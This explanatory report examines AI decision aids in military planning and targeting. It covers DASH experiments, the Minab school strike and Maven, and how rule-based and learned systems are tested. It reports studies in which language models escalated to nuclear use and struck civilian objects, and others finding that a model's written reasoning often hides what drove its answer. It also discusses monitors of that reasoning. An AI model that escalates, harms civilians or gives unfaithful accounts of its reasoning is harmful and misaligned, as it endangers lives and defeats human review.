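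Thunderforge is more clearly a language-model project. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, gave Scale AI a prototype contract for it in March 2025. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that it would combine Scale AI's agents with Microsoft's language models and a software platform from Anduril, a weapons company, and that it would go first to the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. According to beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, several agents criticize a war plan, each from the perspective of a different part of the military, and flag weaknesses planners may have missed. The Indo-Pacific command tried some of this in a tabletop exercise in June 2025.

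Criticizing plans is a sensible first use of a language model, because a foolish objection wastes a few minutes of the staff's time, whereas a foolish plan could get people killed. The danger is that planners may take a lack of objections as a sign that their plan is sound.

Far more people have access to GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial chatbots that the Pentagon announced in December 2025 for over three million service members, civilian staff and contractors. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the portal started with Google's Gemini and added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok in August 2026. All three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. The Pentagon expects people to use ChatGPT for paperwork on planning, policy and logistics, so most of this use will have little to do with targeting. But Probasco and colleagues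 warn that people tend to use a general assistant for tasks that nobody has tested it on, and a chatbot that fills in travel forms will also answer a question about which supply route is safest.

NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System in 2025 and said the system would include language models. That November, its Joint Warfare Centre in Norway held a wargame called *Frontlines of Rasputitsa* to evaluate language models in every part of wargaming. The aim was to find out whether people and AI can work together in such games, according to the centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025).

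Probasco and colleagues note that China's military was asking developers for a "command decision-making model" for battalions and companies before language models became popular. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers with links to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's Llama 2 into ChatBIT, a tool meant for intelligence work and decision support. In 2025, Reuters reported a claim by developers at Xi'an Technological University that their system, based on the Chinese model DeepSeek, could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. The claim is about the system's speed and doesn't address the quality of its assessments.

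### Machine plans against staff plans

The most detailed public comparisons come from a series of US Air Force experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each of the second and third experiments, six companies and a team of Air Force programmers built tools for one step of battle management, and officers worked on simulated problems with and without the tools. In May 2026 the Air Force followed these with MASH, in which officers used three kinds of tool in sequence.

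| Experiment | Task | People alone | Software, or people using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose the best weapons for a target | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Draft courses of action with several steps | About 19 minutes, 48% workable | Under a minute, 97% workable for the best tool |
| MASH, May 2026 | Identify objects, choose weapons and draft courses of action | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six tasks in the same time, by one captain's account |

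After DASH 2, a general told reporters that the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported that the errors were subtle, such as picking the wrong sensor for the weather. The Air Force's account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, states that the tools were about as accurate as people. These accounts can both be true because people also made mistakes.

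The tools may still make different kinds of mistakes from officers, who are less likely to all make the same one. About 70 per cent of the recommendations from one company's tool were valid, and a single change to its code would have raised this to over 90 per cent. One flaw therefore caused most of the tool's errors, and would have kept causing them until someone found it.

Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70 per cent of a batch of 300 were valid, 90 would not work, and an officer would need five hours to find them by checking all 300 for a minute each. The tools ranked their options, so an officer would look at only the first few. It would therefore be useful to know how many of the top-ranked options worked, but the published results don't include that figure.

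DASH 3 has the most impressive result, 97 per cent against 48, but the official figures in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* compare the best tool with typical human performance and omit the other tools' scores. The scenario was also deliberately unfamiliar. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reported that the participants, mostly trained for air operations, had an hour to solve problems that also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

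People and software received the same briefing, about 20 pages of guidance and weapons data. The people forgot parts of it under pressure, a weakness that software can make up for. But the company behind the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and reworded the written guidance to suit its software, which a staff at war may not have time to do. The simulation also couldn't fully represent weather, the factor behind the example error from DASH 2, so people added its effects by hand. The officer in charge, Colonel John Ohlund, said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that drafting courses of action was one of 13 steps in producing a plan that a force can carry out.

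It isn't clear how much of this is evidence about language models, because the Air Force didn't name the companies or break down the methods they used. Some of the tools probably used language models, since Ohlund said that his team had seen no hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) and that language models might struggle with military jargon. But 6,000 solutions in an hour looks more like the output of a program that searches combinations of weapons and targets.

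A further problem with MASH was that each tool worked on the previous tool's output. If three tools were each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). Ohlund described early results, mainly about speed, to DefenseScoop for *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* while the Air Force was still analysing the data. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the Air Force's account of the next DASH, in July 2026, also gives no figure for how many plans would have worked.

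Evidence for Thunderforge is weaker. *Media Monitor* (2026) relays a claim that planning teams completed mission analysis 36 per cent faster in independent testing, with results at least as good as those of control groups, but it doesn't name the tester. Mission analysis is an early stage of planning, in which a staff works out what its orders require. Yet Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement for the company's e-book, applies the same percentage to "strategic and operational planning time" in general.

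### Tests of judgement

A workable plan can still be reckless or illegal. Researchers have mostly tested whether language models propose such plans by giving the models command of a country in a simulated crisis.

The best-known early study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, which Rivera and colleagues published in 2024. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. In each simulation, one model ran all eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and the version of GPT-4 without safety training was the most erratic.

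That study had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine*, by Lamparth and colleagues, compared models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families the same year with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but were more aggressive in some respects. They made much the same choices whether the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

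Military suppliers have since replaced all of these models, so the results are historical, but newer studies have found related problems in newer models. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulations with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 and counts how often they attacked civilian objects. All three did, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. Llama averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation and Gemini 0.90. Drinkall also scored attacks for simulated civilian casualties, and the average score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

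Drinkall argues that choosing a model means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. This applies to Maven, where the Pentagon recruited OpenAI and other companies to take over Anthropic's role after a dispute over terms of use. The new models may rank targets differently even if nobody changes the instructions, the data or the screens. By contrast, when an officer edited TATR's policy file, the changed rule was visible in the file.

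Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested more recent models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash acted as the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model ever gave in to its opponent. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it had a deadline, an effect that a staff officer might not expect.

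In these simulations, unlike in decision support, the models controlled a country and nobody reviewed their choices. A model may also respond to a nuclear crisis in a game as if it were writing a dramatic story. Drinkall doesn't claim to predict how a model adapted for military use would behave. But a tool that drafts three options for a commander also determines which options the commander doesn't see. If the tool is biased towards force, all three options may be too, and even a careful reviewer would be choosing among them.

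Language models can give inconsistent military advice. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), Shrivastava and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to advise, in their own words, on a simulated military crisis. Repeated runs of the same model sometimes produced recommendations with almost nothing in common. The researchers then turned off the random sampling that models use to choose words, and reworded the question without changing its meaning. For most of the models, rewording caused more inconsistency than random sampling had. Two officers with the same problem could get different advice because one wrote "respond to" and the other "deal with", even on a system that always gives the same output for the same input.

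### Written reasons and rule traces

The tools in DASH 2 often gave reasons for their rankings. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reported that these reasons made the officers more confident. The confidence a reason deserves depends on how the software produced it.

A language model that recommended bombing Alder's fuel tanks might give the same explanation as the rule trace, that fuel was the airfield's bottleneck. In the rule-based program, that step helped to produce the recommendation. The language model generates its explanation as it does any other text, by predicting what would plausibly come next. If an officer asks for reasons after the recommendation, the answer can't have influenced the recommendation. The model may give different reasons if asked again, and it can write equally fluent reasons for a plan that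 someone else wrote.

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is better evidence of how a model reached its answer than an explanation written afterward, because the model predicts its answer from text that includes the reasoning. But the model also does a great deal of calculation to produce each word, and the written reasoning may leave out what mattered in that calculation.

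A language model's written reasoning often leaves out something that influenced its answer. In a 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions and looked at cases in which a hint had evidently changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent. When a model drafts a plan, a phrase in the prompt that reveals which option the general prefers might act as such a hint.

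Another Anthropic study from 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced some of the calculations inside a smaller model as it added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum while another calculated its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, carrying the one. The answer was right and the method it described was valid, but the model hadn't used that method.

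Visible reasoning is still useful. OpenAI researchers reported in December 2025 that monitors with access to a model's reasoning caught far more misbehaviour than monitors with access only to its actions and answers. Reviewers should therefore take alarming reasoning seriously, but reasoning that looks fine is much weaker evidence that the recommendation is sound.

An officer can check some claims in a model's written reasons without knowing how the model works. If the stated reason is that the southern bridge can't carry tanks, the officer can check that against the engineers' report. Finding out whether the bridge's condition affected the recommendation takes an experiment. Suppose the model recommends the northern crossing in 14 of 20 runs and usually cites damage to the southern bridge. The officer changes the prompt to say that engineers have repaired the bridge, then runs it another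 20 times. If the model now recommends the northern crossing in only 3 runs, the damage probably mattered. If it still does so in 13, the recommendation had some other cause, which this experiment doesn't identify.

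## How databases, rules and models combine: the Minab school strike

Many current decision aids, most prominently the Maven Smart System, combine written rules, learned models and stored records. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, relied on Maven in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. That morning, US missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. The military's target database still listed the building as part of a naval base, and people have argued since about whether AI was also to blame.

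### The parts of the Maven Smart System

Maven has three main functions: it generates targets, matches munitions to them and assesses the damage after a strike. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) explains that separate components do this work, and that some of them are older than any language model. Their behaviour comes from different places:

| Part | What it does | Written, learned or recorded? |
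|---|---|---|
| Target records and no-strike lists | Supply the location and type of possible targets, and of protected sites such as schools | Recorded |
| Sensor feeds | Supply satellite images, radar signals and intercepted messages | Recorded |
| Object detectors | Mark vehicles, buildings and other objects in images | Learned, with cut-offs that people choose |
| Language model | Summarizes documents and helps users operate the other parts | Learned, with written instructions in the prompt |
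| Ranking and weapon matching | Orders the targets and proposes munitions and units | Not public, probably mostly written |
| Workflow software | Moves each target from one stage to the next | Written |
| Approval | A commander accepts or rejects the target | Human judgement, under written rules |

Accounts of the language model's role conflict. Defense One describes Anthropic's Claude as an add-on that works like a sophisticated interface and doesn't itself recommend targets. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, similarly reports that Claude scans and summarizes documents. But The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

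These accounts may describe the same thing. Suppose an officer asks for all naval facilities near the Strait of Hormuz, and the language model turns the request into a database search and outputs the results. The model has produced a list of targets, but every site on the list came from the database.

An uncertain label can also come to look certain as it moves between the parts. Suppose a detector gives a building a score of 0.62 for "military warehouse", and an analyst in a hurry saves the label without the score. The database now lists the building as a military warehouse, and a written rule gives every military warehouse near a port second priority. The rule trace clearly shows how the rule was applied, but not that the label was uncertain.

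Maven processed targets on a large scale. US forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) gives a figure of 5,500 strikes in the first 11 days, or 500 a day. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. That rate indicates how much reviewing there was to do, not how long anyone had to review each target, because planners had prepared many targets long before and could work on several at once. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted.

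### The strike and the old database entry

The missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh school around 10:45 on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Teachers had heard about the bombing of Tehran and were phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. Reports differ on whether two or three missiles hit the school and its grounds.

Reported death tolls range from 156 to 182. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, and thinks the total could be as high as 168. O'Connor gives 156 dead, 120 of them children. In a July letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026), senators cited reports of at least 175 dead, including about 120 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, a total of 182. Airwars' count is the best documented because it identifies victims by name, but it may omit some.

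The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Just Security's legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails* summarizes satellite evidence that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up separating the building from the base, the watchtowers disappeared and three public entrances opened. The school had blue and pink walls, a sports field painted on the asphalt and a long-standing online presence. Public mapping data reflected the building's conversion to a school.

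The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies target records to US commands, still classified the building as part of the base. Central Command used this outdated information to create the coordinates for the strike, according to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

The main target database, MIDB, is a 1980s system that still depends heavily on manual input, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation reported by The Decoder. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The problem extended beyond Iran, since some American target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

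In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes at Minab and recorded them in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the target database. Others reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the database entry. In the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), a US official similarly said that the people who developed targets didn't know the building was a school.

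The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the images used were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, roughly three years after the fence went up, so their age can't be the whole explanation. Either nobody looked at them closely, or somebody did and the correction never reached the database.

A rule-based system would have failed in the same way, because no program, rule-based or learned, can use a note it never receives. The invented airfield program failed like this when an analyst recorded a town's fuel depot as part of Alder. In 1999, before Maven, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because it relied on an outdated map.

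A learned model might have done better at one step, comparing the images. A program like TATR can't find a playground in a photograph, but a model trained to spot differences between old and new images might have noticed the fence. According to Albergotti, people normally review planned targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send any that look odd for this kind of computer comparison. It isn't clear whether anyone requested a comparison for Minab. One weakness of this procedure is that the software looks for changes only after a person has become suspicious.

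### Warnings, missing reviewers and approval

The military's software apparently warned that the data was old. In July 2026, CNN reported that senior officers had received messages saying the intelligence behind the target list was years out of date and "needed to be re-vetted", according to Common Dreams. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the platform used to develop targets, and that analysts couldn't update everything before the strikes began. According to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, CNN's sources said that senior commanders went ahead anyway for the sake of "expediency".

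These reports don't explain how the alerts worked, but one written rule would be enough to show a warning when nobody has reviewed a record for a certain number of years. If CNN's sources are right, the warnings appeared and people overrode them. A better learned model would not have helped unless commanders had been more willing to act on its warnings.

Analysts could also check the intelligence behind a target through an optional procedure called target vetting. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but nobody has established publicly whether it used this procedure. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a dying career field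 and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill posts.

The no-strike list should have been another safeguard. Planners check proposed targets against this list of protected places, such as schools, hospitals and mosques. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from 2024, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date. The centre was updating it, but the work stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the centre's staff.

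That centre was part of a larger effort to reduce civilian harm, which the Pentagon began in 2022 and the Trump administration ended in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Its teams helped commanders verify that targets were military and contributed to the no-strike lists. NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* reported that Hegseth cut these teams by 90 per cent. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026).

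Ten people dividing 1,000 targets among them, and spending ten minutes on each target, would need about 17 hours each. One person would need 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. Even the full team might have missed the school, because ten minutes with the official records would have turned up only the old entry. But their job was to look for civilians near a target, and a web search would have been an obvious step.

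Finally, a person had to approve the strike. Cooper says a human always makes the final decision on what to strike and when. Lawyers also review targets, but as Just Security points out, a legal review based on the DIA's classification would not have exposed the mistake. The reviewers' signatures could make the target look better checked than it was, because each reviewer may have relied on the same entry.

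### Was AI to blame?

In the first weeks, officials mostly blamed people. Klare cites a New York Times report of 11 March in which officials attributed the strike to "human error in wartime" and called new technology an unlikely cause. A week later, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, made the case in more detail. They said the base was a fixed target of the kind the United States selects long in advance from lists compiled over decades, while the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer look at the images or an internet search could have revealed the school.

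The first two points are good reasons to doubt that a detector or a language model picked out the school. The third is weaker because it compares what people did with what software could have done under instructions that nobody is reported to have given. AI might well have found the school if someone had told it to look, but an analyst with a web browser might well have found it too.

In September 2026 Bloomberg published a different account, based on officials with first-hand knowledge of the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. Калинин (2026) summarizes it in *Провал разведки и технологий*, a Russian-language report in the Ukrainian outlet Focus. According to this account, the causes included bad intelligence, outdated satellite images and too much trust in Maven, which combines data from more than 150 sources. Some of Central Command's staff expected Maven to detect stale or contradictory intelligence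 by itself, but it didn't detect the problem at Minab. Nobody from the civilian-harm team had checked the site either.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. The quotation appears in Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, from a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration. The headline names only AI as a cause, while the text lists it as one of several.

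Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). "Recommended" could mean that a learned model judged the site to be military, or only that the software retrieved the old entry and put it on a list, which a rule-based program could have done just as easily.

The two explanations are compatible. The entry was wrong years before the war, and people were responsible for keeping it up to date. Staff may still have relied on Maven to catch such errors and taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the data was sound. That would be overreliance even if Maven never produced a false statement itself. Just Security raises a related possibility, that an AI tool could present an old classification with unwarranted analytical confidence.

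To show that overreliance contributed to the strike, investigators would need evidence that someone skipped a check because they thought Maven had done it. The public accounts report the expectation but don't identify any check skipped for that reason. CNN's account also makes the expectation look less important, because if commanders had already received warnings that the data was old, they might have responded the same way to another warning from Maven. It would help to know whether the alerts came from Maven itself or from separate software, which the reports leave unclear.

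Defense One blames speed instead, arguing that Maven let Central Command choose targets faster than people could validate them. Witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). This seems the most plausible way Maven contributed. But the speed didn't necessarily depend on machine learning. For fixed sites already in a database, ordinary workflow software could have produced a list of 1,000 targets within minutes, and it was commanders who decided to strike that many on the first day.

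The stale entry and the bypassed warnings are the causes best supported by the public evidence. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI "can speed up that type of error" if it only copies what militaries already do.

The inquiry could settle much of this. An officer from outside Central Command submitted it in April, but the Pentagon hadn't released it by late November. By contrast, the Pentagon published its inquiry into the *Vincennes* shootdown the year it happened. Cohen's sources say that leaders also held off on ordering a standard DIA review of all the intelligence on the strike, and that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews. A US official disputes part of this, saying the inquiry was meant to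 replace the DIA review. In either case, officers who were still choosing targets in Iran had little chance to learn from the mistake.

### Using more AI to check the data

Central Command has since changed how it checks targets. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays another Bloomberg report, describes dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has also added more public information, such as signs of civilian activity, and tightened its procedures for refreshing old targets before a strike.

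These changes address the right problem. Palantir denies that it was responsible for finding flaws in the intelligence, yet Maven now has a function for finding them. The new checks could also cover far more records than a small staff could read.

Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases. If Maven flags a school and an analyst removes the school from one strike list, the old entry stays in the database until somebody changes it. The next planner may get the same entry, and any other program that reads the database without Maven's checks will too.

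People also have to investigate the flags. Suppose 5 sites on a list of 1,000 are civilian, and the new check catches 4 of them while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of the others. Analysts would get about 104 flags, of which 4 are right. Investigating them at half an hour each would take 52 hours. That would be worth doing to save four schools or clinics, but commanders reportedly bypassed this kind of work in February. The fifth site would go unflagged, and reviewers might trust its listing more because the software had checked it.

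The Pentagon is also using AI for the work of the civilian protection staff it cut. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon developed an AI assistant to speed up that work and scrapped a database of records. An assistant may help a specialist get through more cases, but it can't restore the lost records, which would be useful for finding out how often the assistant is wrong.

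### Written limits on a learned model

Engineers can deliberately combine the two methods so that written rules limit what a learned model may recommend. Such a combination is a hybrid system. It is also neurosymbolic if it joins a neural network, the usual kind of learned image or language model, to explicit symbolic rules.

The simplest design is a filter. The learned model gives each site a score, and the program recommends the site only if it also satisfies every written constraint:

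recommend if *s* ≥ 0.8 and *d* > 100 and *a* ≤ 1

Here *s* is the model's score for "military", *d* is the distance in metres to the nearest entry on the no-strike list, and *a* is the number of years since anyone reviewed the record. The numbers are invented, as are these four sites:

| Site | Score | Distance to nearest no-strike entry | Last review of the record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
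| Radar station | 0.94 | 900 m | 3 months ago | Recommended |
| Warehouse beside a clinic | 0.88 | 40 m | 2 months ago | Blocked by the distance rule |
| Barracks | 0.91 | 700 m | 9 years ago | Blocked by the age rule |
| School missing from the no-strike list | 0.86 | 1,200 m | 1 month ago | Recommended |

Because of the filter, the program can't recommend a site within 100 metres of a listed clinic, however badly the model performs. A tester can confirm this without understanding the model, and an officer can read why the program blocked the warehouse.

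But the guarantee covers only places on the list. The fourth site is a school, and it passes because nobody listed it. The age rule doesn't catch it either, because someone reviewed the record last month and confirmed the old classification. This is plausible, since people reportedly reviewed the Minab building several times without correcting its entry. The program applied all three constraints correctly, and its trace would show them as satisfied.

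Two checks also give less protection than they seem to if both depend on the same data. Suppose the model wrongly labels 5 per cent of schools as military, and the no-strike list leaves out 10 per cent. If these errors are independent, both checks miss 5 schools in 1,000. But developers may have trained the model on the same old records that officials used to compile the list. The schools the model mislabels could then all be missing from the list, and both checks would miss 50 in 1,000.

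Another hybrid design uses the learned model to supply facts to the rules. An image model might give a site 0.9 for "playground" and 0.8 for "separate street entrance". A written rule then classifies any site with both as probably a school and sends it to a human reviewer. This can catch a school that is missing from every list, and the reviewer can follow how the rule used the model's findings. But the result still depends on scores that nobody can fully explain and on the date of the image. Given an image of Minab from before the conversion, even a perfect model would find no playground, so the rule wouldn't send the site for review.

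Developers can also build a constraint into training by adding a penalty to the loss whenever the model gives a high military score to a site on the no-strike list. With the loss function from the vehicle example, a listed school that scores 0.9 adds 2.30 to the loss, or 23 if developers make such mistakes count ten times as much. The model then learns to avoid high scores for sites that resemble listed schools, which may also protect some unlisted schools. However, the penalty only discourages high scores, and the trained model could still give a listed school 0.9, so developers who want a guarantee have to keep the filter as well.

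Someone also has to decide whether a constraint blocks a target or only produces a warning. The Minab alerts evidently allowed commanders to continue. A strict limit on the age of records would have stopped the strike if nobody had reviewed the entry recently, but it would also have removed many other targets whose intelligence was more than a decade old. A commander under pressure might have raised the limit from one year to fifteen. With a written limit, investigators can at least find out who changed it and when, if the software keeps a log.

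A constraint protects civilians best when its data comes from a different source than the target list. At Minab, a rule that paused strikes on any building marked as a school in public maps or business listings would probably have caught the mistake without any machine learning. Iran could exploit such a rule by listing its barracks as schools, so a person would have to review each paused strike. In February, however, Central Command had one person left on its civilian-harm team.

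## Testing written rules and testing learned behaviour

Testers can read one rule and confirm that a filter will never recommend a site within 100 metres of a listed clinic. They can't confirm that a learned model gives schools low scores by reading it, so they have to run it on many examples and estimate how it will do on everything else.

### Searching a rule set for faults

Software can find some faults in a rule set without any knowledge of war:

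| Fault | Example | How software finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | One rule recommends fuel tanks whenever fuel is the bottleneck, and another forbids attacks on tanks near a town | Search for a case that meets both rules' conditions |
| Gap | Fuel is the bottleneck but the tanks are underground, so no rule recommends a target | Search for a case in which no rule gives a result |
| Unreachable rule | A rule requires good weather and a cloud ceiling below 3,000 feet, but another classes any ceiling below 3,500 feet as poor weather | Search for conditions that can't hold together |
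| Circular rules | Massed artillery leads the program to predict radio traffic, which it then counts as evidence of massed artillery | Link each rule to the rules that use its conclusion, and search for a loop |

If a program has few conditions, a computer can try every combination. The invented airfield program picks a target based on whether fuel is the bottleneck and whether the tanks are above ground. That makes four combinations, and trying them all reveals the one that gives no target.

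Each added yes-or-no condition doubles the number of combinations. Twenty conditions give 2²⁰, or about a million, which a computer that tries a million per second can finish in about a second. Sixty give 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, which would take the same computer more than 36,000 years.

Testers can often avoid testing every combination because many conditions don't affect each other. If 60 conditions fall into three groups of 20, and no group affects another, there are only about three million combinations to try. When logic software finds that two conditions can't both be true, it can also skip every combination in which both are true. These shortcuts work less well the more the rules depend on one another.

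Testers then compare the program with experts on sample cases. The experts should write down their answers before they see the program's, or they may defer to it. Testers also need to know how often experts agree among themselves. If two targeteers choose the same target in 14 of 20 cases, a program that matches one of them in 14 is doing about as well as a colleague.

### Correct software and correct rules

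A program can follow its rules perfectly even when the rules are wrong. In software engineering, verification checks that a program does what its specification requires, and validation checks that the specification suits the real world.

One rule gives missile A a kill probability of 0.6 against a parked aircraft, and a mathematician could prove that the program always returns 0.84 for two missiles. The proof would still hold if the missile really destroyed only 30 per cent of parked aircraft, even though the right answer would then be 0.51. Finding the missile's real success rate requires firing missiles at aircraft or studying records of past attacks. Patriot's software likewise applied its missile criteria as written when it classified a British Tornado as a missile.

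Engineers can validate a rule about a missile's flight on a test range, but they can't test a rule about an enemy general's decisions that way. Probasco and colleagues cite a review which found that, apart from physics-based models, few tactical or operational models had ever been adequately validated. Militaries still give commanders models that haven't been. People can therefore check a rule set thoroughly for contradictions and still know little about whether its advice is good.

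### Why testers sample a learned model

A grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, can take about 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ forms. Testers can't try them all, and they can't split the problem into separate groups as they can with rules, because almost any pixel may affect the score.

Mathematicians can prove some narrow facts about a learned model, for example that no tiny change in brightness will change how it classifies a particular picture. They can't prove that it recognizes schools, because nobody has a formal definition of what a school looks like from above. Testers therefore collect pictures whose correct labels they know, run the model on them and count its mistakes.

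Suppose the model makes no mistakes. If its true error rate is *p*, it has a chance of 1 − *p* of getting one case right, and a chance of (1 − *p*)ⁿ of getting *n* independent cases right. Testers look for the error rate at which such a clean result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

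*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If a model completes *n* trials without an error, its error rate is below roughly 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. 300 error-free trials therefore support a claim of under 1 per cent, and 3,000 support a claim of under 0.1 per cent. A model with an error rate of exactly 1 per cent would pass all 300 trials with a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent.

A model with an error rate of 1 per cent or more would pass this test at most about one time in 20. This does not mean that a model that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being good. If a company keeps submitting poor models and reports only the one that passed, the result is much weaker evidence.

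A single mistake in 300 trials raises the limit from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. Even the stricter standard may not be enough in a large war. At a thousand targets a day, as at the start of the war with Iran, an error rate of 0.1 per cent would mean one wrong target a day. Testers would need 300,000 trials without a mistake to support a claim of at most one wrong target in 100 days.

The same arithmetic applies when testers run a rule-based program on sample cases. Twenty cases without a mistake support only the claim that the error rate is under 14 per cent (for so few trials, the exact formula gives a slightly lower limit than 3/*n*). But testers can also read the written rules and choose cases to check them. TATR's rules changed an airfield's rating when more than 25 per cent of its aircraft were in the open, so a tester could check both sides of the cut-off by trying 10 and then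 11 aircraft out of 40. A learned model also has cut-offs, but testers can't look them up to choose cases this way.

### What the sample leaves out

The bound assumes that the trials are independent. If testers use 30 video frames of each of 10 trucks, they have 300 pictures but closer to 10 independent trials, because a model that recognizes a truck in one frame will probably recognize it in the next. Ten trials without an error support only the claim that the error rate is under 26 per cent.

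The bound also holds only for conditions like those in the sample. Suppose 285 of 300 test pictures show clear weather and 15 show snow, and the model gets them all right. Testers can claim an error rate under 1 per cent for the whole mixture, but the 15 snow pictures alone support only "under 18 per cent". If the army then fights in winter, the snow figure is the relevant one. The test sets no limit on the error rate in fog, which isn't in the sample. The effect of a change in conditions can be large, as when Maven's models did much worse in the Philippines than in Afghanistan.

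Wars provide few good data samples. Probasco and colleagues note that enemies hide their most valuable equipment, which is often rare to begin with, and that even events such as uprisings number in the hundreds at most. They think adding simulated cases works for missiles, ships and tanks, whose mechanics engineers understand and can test, but is much less dependable for human decisions.

Testers must also know the right answer for each case. They know it when they photograph their own truck in a field, but after a real strike, nobody may ever find out who was in the building. The cases that someone did investigate may be unusual. The enemy also changes its behaviour during a war, so last month's cases may not represent next month's.

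### Testing again after an update

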